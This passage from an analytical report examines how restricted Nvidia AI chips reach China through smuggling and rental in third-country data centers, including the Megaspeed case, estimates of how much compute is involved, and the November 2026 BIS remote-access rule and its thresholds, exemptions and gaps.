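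The same practice can hide smuggling. A server made in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia may appear in China's records as Taiwanese, so the $3.8 billion would not include it. The gap could therefore overstate or understate smuggling through Malaysia, and Juniewicz says only that the figures are consistent with such smuggling.

Rising imports into Malaysia are even weaker evidence of smuggling. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached about $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia was building many data centers at the time, and companies had reason to stock up before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. The figures show that plenty of hardware was available to smugglers, but they don't show that any of it left Malaysia.

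*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, gives a much larger total. It estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. An H100 takes roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would raise the figure in H100-equivalents. The total is above Epoch AI's median, but it also includes most of 2026.

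The firm's main method is to compare the chips that leave the factories with the chips it can locate in data centers outside China. Since it began tracking them, it has always found fewer in data centers than left the factories. Smuggling could explain the shortfall, but some chips may instead be in warehouses waiting for a building or a power connection, or in data centers the firm does not know about. Only paying customers can see the firm's detailed figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shortfall these explanations might account for.

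The public part of the argument uses trade data. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. The gap alone proves little, because Nanos and colleagues explain that China counts Taiwanese goods that arrive through other countries. Lawful shipments of ordinary servers would also widen the gap.

Nanos and colleagues have better evidence on prices. Chinese trade with Malaysia and Indonesia implies an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average jumped in 2026. Any ordinary servers included would lower the average, so many of the machines must be AI servers. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, much of it direct imports into China.

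Some of this trade could be lawful, because BIS began considering licenses for the H200 in January 2026, but licensed sales cannot explain most of it. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, they would be worth about $2 billion, less than a fifth of the suspicious trade.

Nanos and colleagues also believe that the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points to a gap in the rules that lets Chinese-owned companies located in the US buy AI chips without a license, which would make re-export easier. If Nanos and colleagues are right, stricter controls on Southeast Asia alone would miss much of the smuggling.

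### Tracing individual shipments

Researchers can also search contracts and shipping records for restricted chips by name. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, describes three routes that the group found:

- **Universities:** Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry.
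- **Shipments through other countries:** Between 2023 and 2025, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.
- **Hidden owners:** Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner used similar records in *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) to find six shipments worth $642,060 in total. On one route, a company in Vietnam called Etron obtained A100s that had come from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan. The records then lead to a company in the Chinese city of Suzhou, also called Etron.

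These findings are more concrete than a gap in trade statistics because they identify the product and often the buyer. They also help answer the objection that smuggled chips mostly serve commercial users, since many of the universities work with the defense industry. But the purchases and shipments that C4ADS traced total only about $15 million, or 0.6% of the value in the Super Micro case. Kondi says this figure almost certainly understates the real volume, because C4ADS counted only chips named in a document. Such a search would miss anyone who labels servers as electric components.

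### Nvidia's change of position

According to the Super Micro indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Nvidia disputed for years that smuggling was a problem. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China.

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

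Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did not accept that the company had broken the law. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. His statement leaves open whether Nvidia should have been more suspicious, and it gives little information about the server makers and resellers that handle many of the chips after Nvidia sells them. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China, according to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

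Nvidia earns more when the rules are loose, and evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for tightening them. Huang therefore had a financial reason to deny smuggling, which makes his admission more credible and his earlier denials less credible. He testified that he probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025, but that doesn't establish whether he knew when he made the statement in May.

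The senators also asked how many chips had reached China, but Huang gave no figure. McGuire argues that investigators should now examine the records of Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to each data center. Epoch AI's estimate could then use actual shipments instead of an assumed detection rate, which is the estimate's largest source of uncertainty.

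## Renting restricted chips in third-country data centers

Chinese companies can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. Until November 2026, remote access to chips in data centers in countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan was generally legal, even when BIS would not have let the companies buy the chips.

### How a rental works

An operator buys servers and installs them in a data center. A customer rents some or all of them, uploads its code and training data, runs the job and downloads the result.

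Training a model produces a file of parameters. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Training data can be much larger, and some companies fly it out instead of sending it over the internet. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI companies dodge U.S. chip curbs* describes engineers taking suitcases of hard drives to countries where they can use Nvidia chips. People in the industry said that training abroad had become more attractive because smuggling chips had become harder.

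Rented chips are good enough for most of the work that worries US officials. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Washington think tank Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) judges them more than sufficient for training the strongest models and analyzing intelligence. Autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions are exceptions because they need chips on site.

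Many Chinese companies use chips both abroad and in China. In *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, people in the data center industry describe a common compromise in which developers train their models abroad and run the finished models in China, where weaker chips are often good enough. Using chips abroad for training frees chips in China to serve users.

A renter still lacks some of the things that an owner has:

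| | Renting abroad | Owning chips in China |
|---|---|---|
| Train a large model | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the trained model after a US cutoff | Yes | Yes |
| Keep using the chips after a cutoff | No, if the operator complies | Yes |
| Put the chips in a weapon or a closed military network | No | Yes |
| Hide the work from the operator | Not reliably | Yes |

Some opponents of controls on remote access argue that if Chinese developers depend on rented chips, the US can cut them off in a crisis. It can do so only once, they say, so it should not waste the threat. The weakness of this argument is that a cutoff stops the next training run, but the customer keeps every model it has already trained.

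The last row suggests another argument for leaving rental alone, which is that it could give the US intelligence on Chinese customers. Cloud companies can technically monitor what their customers run, although they generally say they don't, and US law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners from American providers. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question, but thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries because the US government can see less there. If so, the customers of most interest to US agencies are choosing data centers that are harder to monitor.

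### Why it was legal

US export controls apply when someone ships a controlled item or hands it to a new owner. In a rental, the operator keeps the chip and the customer receives only the results of calculations. BIS did not treat those results, or the use of the chip, as an export.

The operator had to have bought the chips lawfully. According to Grunewald, renting to Chinese companies was generally legal as long as the owner of the chips did not itself count as Chinese under the headquarters test. 财经 lists three things that could still break US law:

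- a company on the Entity List or a US sanctions list rents controlled compute without permission
- a customer hides its real owner behind a shell company or gives the operator false documents
- someone ships the chips on to China

The same freedom applied to data centers inside the United States. Tan explains that BIS has little power over them because selling chips to a company in the US is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Tan suspects that Chinese companies rent there too, but there is little evidence.

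Politicians don't always distinguish renting chips from smuggling them. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, grouped "remote access workarounds" with smuggling as ways to "evade or outright violate" export controls, according to Hendrix. Most rentals before November 2026 did not violate the controls, though they may have evaded them.

### Who rents

Tan gives several examples. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At least eleven Chinese organizations with links to the state have sought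 restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

Individual rentals seem large enough to matter, although Tan mentions an objection that INF Tech's chips could adapt an existing model but were "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one of the strongest kind. If each chip counts as 2.53 H100s, as in Nvidia's GB200 systems, INF Tech had about 5,800 H100-equivalents. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them about 100 days at their theoretical peak, or around eight months at 40% of it. That is possible, though too slow for a company racing the leading American developers. Tencent's order is about six times as large, and its chips could finish the same run in less than two months.

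Tan writes that Chinese companies have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned compute in contracts of five to seven years, which may cover most of a chip's useful life. Renting a chip for that long differs from owning it mainly in legal terms.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how small that difference can become. C4ADS (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

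Megaspeed's rise began just after BIS extended the headquarters test worldwide in October 2023. Three weeks later, according to McGuire, a holding company owned by Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly created company in Singapore. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. On paper, Megaspeed now had a Singaporean parent, so suppliers could sell it restricted chips without a license.

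Megaspeed had no customers at the time and had never run a data center. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, enough to buy about 170 chips at the average price it later paid.

Alibaba helped make the business possible by committing to rent from Megaspeed, which then raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips. Grunewald writes that Alibaba also reportedly lent Megaspeed money, taking Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, and that it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. Yet neither the loan nor the rental contract made Megaspeed Chinese under the headquarters test, which does not depend on who pays for or uses the chips.

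From 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. Grunewald estimates that this is more than three times the number of H200s that later entered mainland China under US licenses.

Megaspeed got some of these chips indirectly. McGuire writes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. Nvidia's refusal to sell therefore did little to stop Megaspeed from growing. One possible source of the chips is Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers and could buy AI chips without a license because it is in the United States.

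The case raises two legal questions. One is whether Megaspeed was really a Singaporean company. New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and were told that most of the directors were based in China. C4ADS's findings about its owners also suggest that it was not really Singaporean. If Megaspeed was actually headquartered in China, its suppliers needed licenses they did not have, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. If it was Singaporean, renting those chips to Alibaba was generally legal.

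The other question is whether all the chips stayed abroad. In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. According to Grunewald, Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Jensen Huang has claimed that Nvidia "counted every one."

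US officials suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips, which the company categorically denies. Public evidence does not settle whether it did, because outsiders cannot verify either the first audit, which found 50,000 chips missing, or Nvidia's later count. A list of the chips' serial numbers and locations would resolve most of the dispute.

PBS News reported in December 2026 that Jensen Huang had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, whom the US government suspects of being a Chinese spy. He disputes that she is a Chinese asset and told the Senate that he did not know of any diversion by Megaspeed at the time. When Singapore authorities detained Alice Huang, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was happening. The Justice Department then took over the investigation.

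The Megaspeed case exposed a gap in the headquarters test, whatever investigators find about smuggling. A Chinese company could finance a foreign operator, reserve its chips and use them for years without counting as the buyer.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies know who their customers are and could in principle add up the rentals, but they did not have to report them. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, knew of no provider that shared such figures publicly or with the US government, and so estimated lower and upper bounds on the total.

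The lower bound comes from deals that journalists have reported. They add up to about 670,000 H100-equivalents.

For the upper bound, King starts with everything that might be for rent:

1. The main American chip designers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025.
2. Without sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, about 16 million remain.
3. Without the chips that leading American AI developers use, about 11 million remain.
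4. After an adjustment for Nvidia's smaller customers, about 9 million remain.

Chinese companies could reach 9 million only by renting every chip on the open market. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound, if the press reports are accurate. That would already raise China's compute by more than 60%. The lower bound is also uncertain, since it leaves out unreported deals and may include capacity promised but not yet built.

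Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible inputs, to arrive at about 1 million H100-equivalents. This was part of their estimate of all the compute available to China, about 2.7 million. As a check, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need and arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement offers limited reassurance because ChinaTalk acknowledged that the second analysis involved "much more vibes-based guessing." In the first analysis, ChinaTalk argued that the government can't know how China uses American compute without information from cloud companies.

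The most widely reported figures come from an October 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It forecasts that China will be renting about 1 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million at the end of 2027. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the forecast covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. China's total compute would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027, so rental would account for more than two-fifths of the growth.

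The 2027 forecast assumes that trends from before the new rule continue, so it describes what Chinese companies might have rented if BIS had done nothing. IFP also called for tighter limits on remote access in its report, so it was not neutral, though its 2026 figure is close to ChinaTalk's.

Chip rentals had room to grow. Data center capacity under contract in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to Structure Research figures cited by 财经. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 2,300 megawatts would run about 1.6 million H100s. But much of this capacity is for other customers and other kinds of computing, and some of it may not have been built yet.

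A million H100-equivalents is a lot for China, but OpenAI alone probably had more than that at the end of 2025.

### Smuggled and rented chips together

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute." IFP's figures give a similar result. It attributes about 24% of China's compute to rental and 22% to smuggling, as reported by 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, an article on a Korean news site. The calculation is:

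combined share = (smuggled + rented) ÷ (smuggled + rented + legally imported + made in China)

Of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents in IFP's total, about 1.1 million (24%) are rented and about 1 million (22%) are smuggled. The other 2.5 million are legal imports and Chinese-made chips.

Rented chips count as China's compute here even though they are in other countries. Excluding them, smuggled chips would make up about 29% of the total, close to the one-third share implied by Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025.

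The combined share is uncertain because both estimates are. With the other 2.5 million H100-equivalents unchanged, the share would fall to about 28% if smugglers brought in only 290,000 (the bottom of Epoch AI's range) and Chinese companies rented only 670,000 (King's figure). It would rise to about 52% if smugglers brought in 1.6 million (the top of Epoch's range) and Chinese companies rented 1.1 million. Errors in the figures for legal imports and Chinese production could move it further in either direction.

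So the "almost half" estimate could easily be off by ten or fifteen percentage points. But even in the low case, smuggling and rental supply more than a quarter of China's compute, which is enough for these routes to matter. How much of that comes through third countries is less clear, because smugglers may get some chips from the United States and Chinese companies may also rent in American data centers.

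### Kimi K3 and the August 2026 review

BIS knew about remote access for years but did little about it before a Chinese model made the issue urgent. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, said remote access was "something we were consistently concerned about," according to OODA Loop.

In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale, meaning that it had trained its own model on the other model's output. He also accused Moonshot of training on a cluster of GB300s, some of Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell systems, in Thailand, which he regarded as a way around US export controls.

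China's foreign ministry responded the next day. It credited the country's progress in AI to self-reliance and openness, and objected to turning technology and trade into political issues.

A few days after Kratsios's post, the enforcement arm of BIS began reviewing how Chinese AI companies get access to Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two lists the office was compiling. One covered countries with black markets that move chips into China, and the other covered countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely, even though remote use was not illegal.

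Kimi K3 had this effect because it suggested that Chinese companies could get close to the best American models with chips they were not allowed to buy. If Moonshot trained on Blackwell chips in Thailand, the US ban on selling those chips to China did not stop the company from using them.

Kimi K3's benchmark score does not prove that rented chips made the model strong. If Kratsios was right about distillation, some of its strength came from Anthropic's model. Moonshot may also have used smuggled chips inside China, as the disputed financing filings suggest.

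US policy was also inconsistent at the time. The Commerce Department had shelved a draft rule to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, Stanciuc writes, and Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the department. The government was allowing H200 sales to China while its officials complained about smuggling of the same chip.

It was unclear whether BIS had the power to act. Stanciuc points out that its authority was designed for the movement of physical goods and might not cover a cloud contract. Tan argues more confidently that BIS could attach conditions to the licenses under which foreign data centers receive American chips. That works only if the sale needs a license. In practice, a Malaysian or Singaporean operator without a Chinese parent did not need one, so BIS would first have had to require licenses for those countries.

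Congress was considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote access itself as an export, even when the data center is in the United States. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it was still pending in the Senate when the review began. Nvidia, which sells the chips that foreign operators rent out, was expected to fight any such limit. In November, BIS used its existing powers to require licenses for large rentals.

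## The November 2026 rule on third-country data centers

BIS released its remote-access rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. A data center outside the US that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies now needs a license for its American chips. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, tightens the checks that chip factories must make, and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

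The rule is an "interim final rule," meaning BIS put it into force before asking the public for comments. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump left for Asia the day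 the rule came out, expecting to meet Xi Jinping. After the reversals on the H20 and the Affiliates Rule, companies could not be sure this rule would remain in force after the next round of trade talks.

### How the rule reaches rented chips

BIS has held that rental is not an export since an advisory opinion of January 2009, which it reaffirmed in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires a license to send chips to a data center that will use them in a particular way, but it still does not treat rental as an export. Wiley concludes that BIS has considerably narrowed its old position but not abandoned it.

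Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license when it has "knowledge" of two facts:

- the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of compute, directly or indirectly, to another company
- that company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5

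A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

In US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a seller willfully avoids the facts. A chip dealer therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the customers are. But if it asks and gets a convincing lie, it probably has no knowledge and needs no license.

The word "indirectly" covers chains of resellers. If a Malaysian operator leases its servers to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents them to a developer in Beijing, the compute still counts as going to a Chinese company. The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it applies even if the servers are in Japan or Norway. Johnson incorrectly describes it as a restriction on data centers in countries under a US arms embargo.

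The control applies to advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Many other export controls ignore American parts in a foreign-made product if they make up only a small share of its value. This control has no such exemption, according to Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on complying with such rules. An American chip therefore stays under the control even if a server maker in Thailand builds it into a larger machine.

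BIS will review applications case by case, so it remains free to approve them, although McGuire writes that the rule "prohibited" China from renting large quantities of chips that it could not buy. In one respect, renting is still easier than buying. A Chinese company that wants to buy Blackwell chips for its own data center in Kuala Lumpur faces a presumption of denial, while a Malaysian operator that applies to rent the same chips to that company faces no presumption either way.

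The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how BIS decides applications, and it had not announced those decisions by early December. If BIS approves most applications, Chinese companies will keep their compute, and the main benefit to the US will be learning who rents it.

### How many chips the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

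A data center can rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies without exceeding the threshold. One more takes the total to 12,000,656. The limit is lower for newer chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 570 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, in GB200 systems | about 40,000 | about 300 |

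Four full 72-chip racks of GB200 systems stay within the limit, and a fifth exceeds it.

The threshold, equal to about 757 H100s, is far too low for training a leading model. That many chips would need more than two years for a training run of 10^26 operations at their theoretical peak, and more than five years at 40% of that peak. The 20,000 H100s that could finish the run in about a month are 26 times the threshold. The known rentals are also well above it. INF Tech's Blackwell chips in Indonesia are almost eight times the threshold, and Tencent's order in Japan is about 50 times, if each chip counts like those in a GB200 system.

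Smaller jobs are still possible. In three months at 40% of their peak speed, 757 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the large run. That is enough to adapt an existing model or train a modest new one. The chips could also run a large model for users. At one byte each, Kimi K3's parameters fill 35 H100s, so 757 would hold up to 21 copies.

Chinese companies could try to keep the compute they rent by spreading it over many data centers, each within the threshold. By King's lower estimate, they rent 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would require nearly 900 separate data centers. Combining these for one training run would risk BIS counting them together. Splitting may work for a start-up or for running finished models, but it can't replace the large clusters.

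BIS also left some doubt about whose compute an operator must add up. Its summary of the rule refers to compute for "companies" from the listed countries, while its background section refers to "an entity." If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s in the same building, they exceed the threshold only when counted together, as a cautious operator would count them.

### Chips that are already abroad

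A control on new shipments would have left out the chips that foreign data centers already own. BIS dealt with these in two ways.

Under one provision, the owner or operator of a data center that bought its chips for other customers must get a license before starting to rent a significant volume to Chinese companies. BIS treats the switch as a new transfer of the chips, even if they never leave the building. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement applies to whoever has the chips at the time, including someone who was not part of the original sale. An operator that bought its servers second-hand would therefore need a license too.

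The other provision covers data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule. These data centers must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions." Their operators therefore bear the risk that BIS will not decide in time.

An operator in this position has three options. It can apply and hope for approval, reduce its Chinese business to 757 H100s, or carry on and risk getting no more American chips. Losing future chips is a serious threat to a cloud company that plans to buy every new generation, but a much weaker one to a company that has already bought what it needs and has a single Chinese customer under contract for five to seven years.

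A narrower transition rule gives certain shipments 30 days to arrive under the old conditions if they were already on their way when the rule took effect.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems," the software that shopping sites and social media apps use to choose what each user sees. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat." A Chinese shopping site can thus rent 3,000 H100s, four times the threshold, in Malaysia for its recommendations without the operator needing a license.

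The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it makes the limit depend on what the chips are used for. Recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips and use much the same arithmetic. Some companies need both, as ByteDance does for TikTok and its language models.

### The five countries

BIS also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. This requirement is separate from the one for remote access, has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold, and applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. It also covers sales within each country, so a Malaysian company can no longer sell spare H100s to another Malaysian-owned company without a license.

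The requirement targets smuggling as well as rental. Under the earlier rules, a seller decided for itself whether a little-known company in Bangkok was a credible buyer of $100 million of servers. Now the seller has to ask BIS, which can compare the application with intelligence and with other orders that no single seller can see. A front company can still lie on the application, but it has to deceive both the seller and BIS.

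Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need this license if the seller reports the transaction. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. The exclusion keeps a large amount of low-risk trade out of the licensing system, and US courts can easily reach an American parent. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets.

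The Commerce Secretary can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS warned that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Their countries could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. The threat is meant to make it less useful for smugglers to respond, as they usually do, by moving to another country.

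### Chip factories and the end of the Diffusion Rule

A Chinese company that can't rent Nvidia chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them. To catch this, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (January 2025) requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise. If the presumption stands, the export controls on AI chips apply to that chip.

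BIS had made its rules easier for chip designers it trusts, either because it has approved them or because they have a transitional "authorized" status. Other designers must show in other ways that their chip is harmless. The November rule removes some of those ways for designers in places where AI chips require a license, and for some designers whose parent company is there.

The timing makes this change stricter than it looks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved both the key date for authorized status and the deadline for applying to become an approved designer to December 31, 2026. After that, designers with neither status will have fewer ways to get a chip made. McGuire sees the change as restoring a Biden-era barrier, never fully enforced, that keeps Chinese shell companies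 from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, removing the country caps, several license exceptions, and the control on the parameters of unpublished AI models.

BIS also had to restore the older list of restricted destinations, which the Diffusion Rule had replaced with a worldwide license requirement. Sales to countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam again need a license under the pre-2025 approach, and sales to the five new countries also need one. A sale to a Japanese-owned company in Japan needs no license unless a Chinese company will rent more than the threshold.

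### Hard cases

Suppose a Chinese start-up rents 700 H100s from a Japanese operator that has no other Chinese customers. The chips total about 11.1 million TPP, so the operator doesn't need a license. If the chips are Blackwells from GB200 systems, they total about 28 million TPP, and the operator needs one.

The length of the rental seems to make no difference, because TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, not how much they calculate in total. Over five years at 40% of their peak, the 700 H100s could perform almost 10^26 operations. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a week gets less than half a percent of that but exceeds the threshold. A limit based on speed makes sense against developers who are racing and can't wait five years for a model, but it does less to stop a customer that can wait, such as a weapons laboratory that runs simulations year after year.

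An operator with 500 H100s at each of two sites has about 7.9 million TPP per site and about 15.8 million in total. It needs a license only if the sites are "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The sites probably count as linked if the operator's software moves a Chinese customer's jobs between them, but probably not if they share an owner but have separate systems and customers.

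How the rule applies is less clear when the customer links the sites. A developer could rent 500 chips from each of two unrelated operators, train on both sets and exchange the results over the internet. Each operator would see only its own 500 chips and might not know about the other operator. Even if BIS regards the sites as linked, each operator could truthfully say it didn't know about the link.

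Under the headquarters test, selling even one H100 to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent already requires a license. If the company rents chips instead, the data center operator needs a license above the new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. The Singapore address avoids neither requirement as long as the seller and operator know about the parent.

A new Singaporean holding company was enough to make Megaspeed look non-Chinese to its suppliers. Under the new rule, a supplier that knew about Megaspeed's contract to rent the chips to Alibaba would need a license whatever Megaspeed's own nationality. It would also need one because the chips were going to Singapore or Malaysia. BIS has closed this gap without having to decide where a company like Megaspeed is really headquartered.

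A Chinese developer might still avoid the license requirement as a customer by putting a Singaporean company at the top of its corporate structure and renting through it. BIS requires data centers to look for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in China, which should expose many such arrangements. But the license requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered. If a Chinese investor controls a company that really is run from Singapore, the data center operator must identify the investor but may not need a license.

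**An American cloud company in Malaysia** can receive chips without the license for Malaysia because its headquarters are in the US. That exclusion doesn't cover remote access. If the company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a developer in Shanghai, it exceeds the threshold and needs a license like any other operator. If it offers the same developer 1,000 H100s in Texas, the rule doesn't apply because no chip leaves the US.

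Suppose the shopping site with 3,000 H100s in Malaysia decides to train a language model on its recommender cluster. The exemption no longer covers this use, and the cluster exceeds the threshold, so the operator needs a license before the switch. In practice, the customer can make the switch by changing its code. The operator may notice a change in network traffic or power use, but only if it is monitoring for one.

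An operator that never asks again after signing the contract could be accused of avoiding the facts, but even monthly checks might miss a customer that trains its language model at night. If only 700 of the 3,000 chips are training the language model, the operator also needs to know whether the other 2,300 still count toward the threshold. It could ask BIS for advice, or avoid the problem by running the two kinds of work on separate clusters.

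### What supporters of stricter rules still object to

McGuire calls the new rule "a positive step," but Chinese-owned companies inside the United States, such as Inspur's affiliate Aivres, can still buy AI chips without a license. The rule now requires Aivres to get a license before it sends its servers to an operator in Singapore or Malaysia. However, a company that intends to smuggle won't apply for one, and it will already have the chips.

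Chinese companies can also still rent computing power from data centers in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written before the rule, called cloud access the "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. Until Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, the new rule gives Chinese companies a reason to move their rentals from Johor to Texas. That would be an odd result, but not entirely bad for US security, because American authorities can investigate and cut off a data center in Texas much more easily than one in Malaysia.

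The other main complaint is that the rule relies on businesses to police their own customers. McGuire argues that the congressional hearings on Nvidia showed the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. The chipmaker, the server maker and the data center all earn money when a sale goes through, yet each is supposed to look for reasons to stop it. In the five named countries, BIS at least reviews a license application before the chips ship, but in Japan and most of Europe it may hear nothing unless a seller or operator decides there is a problem.

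### What companies and their lawyers object to

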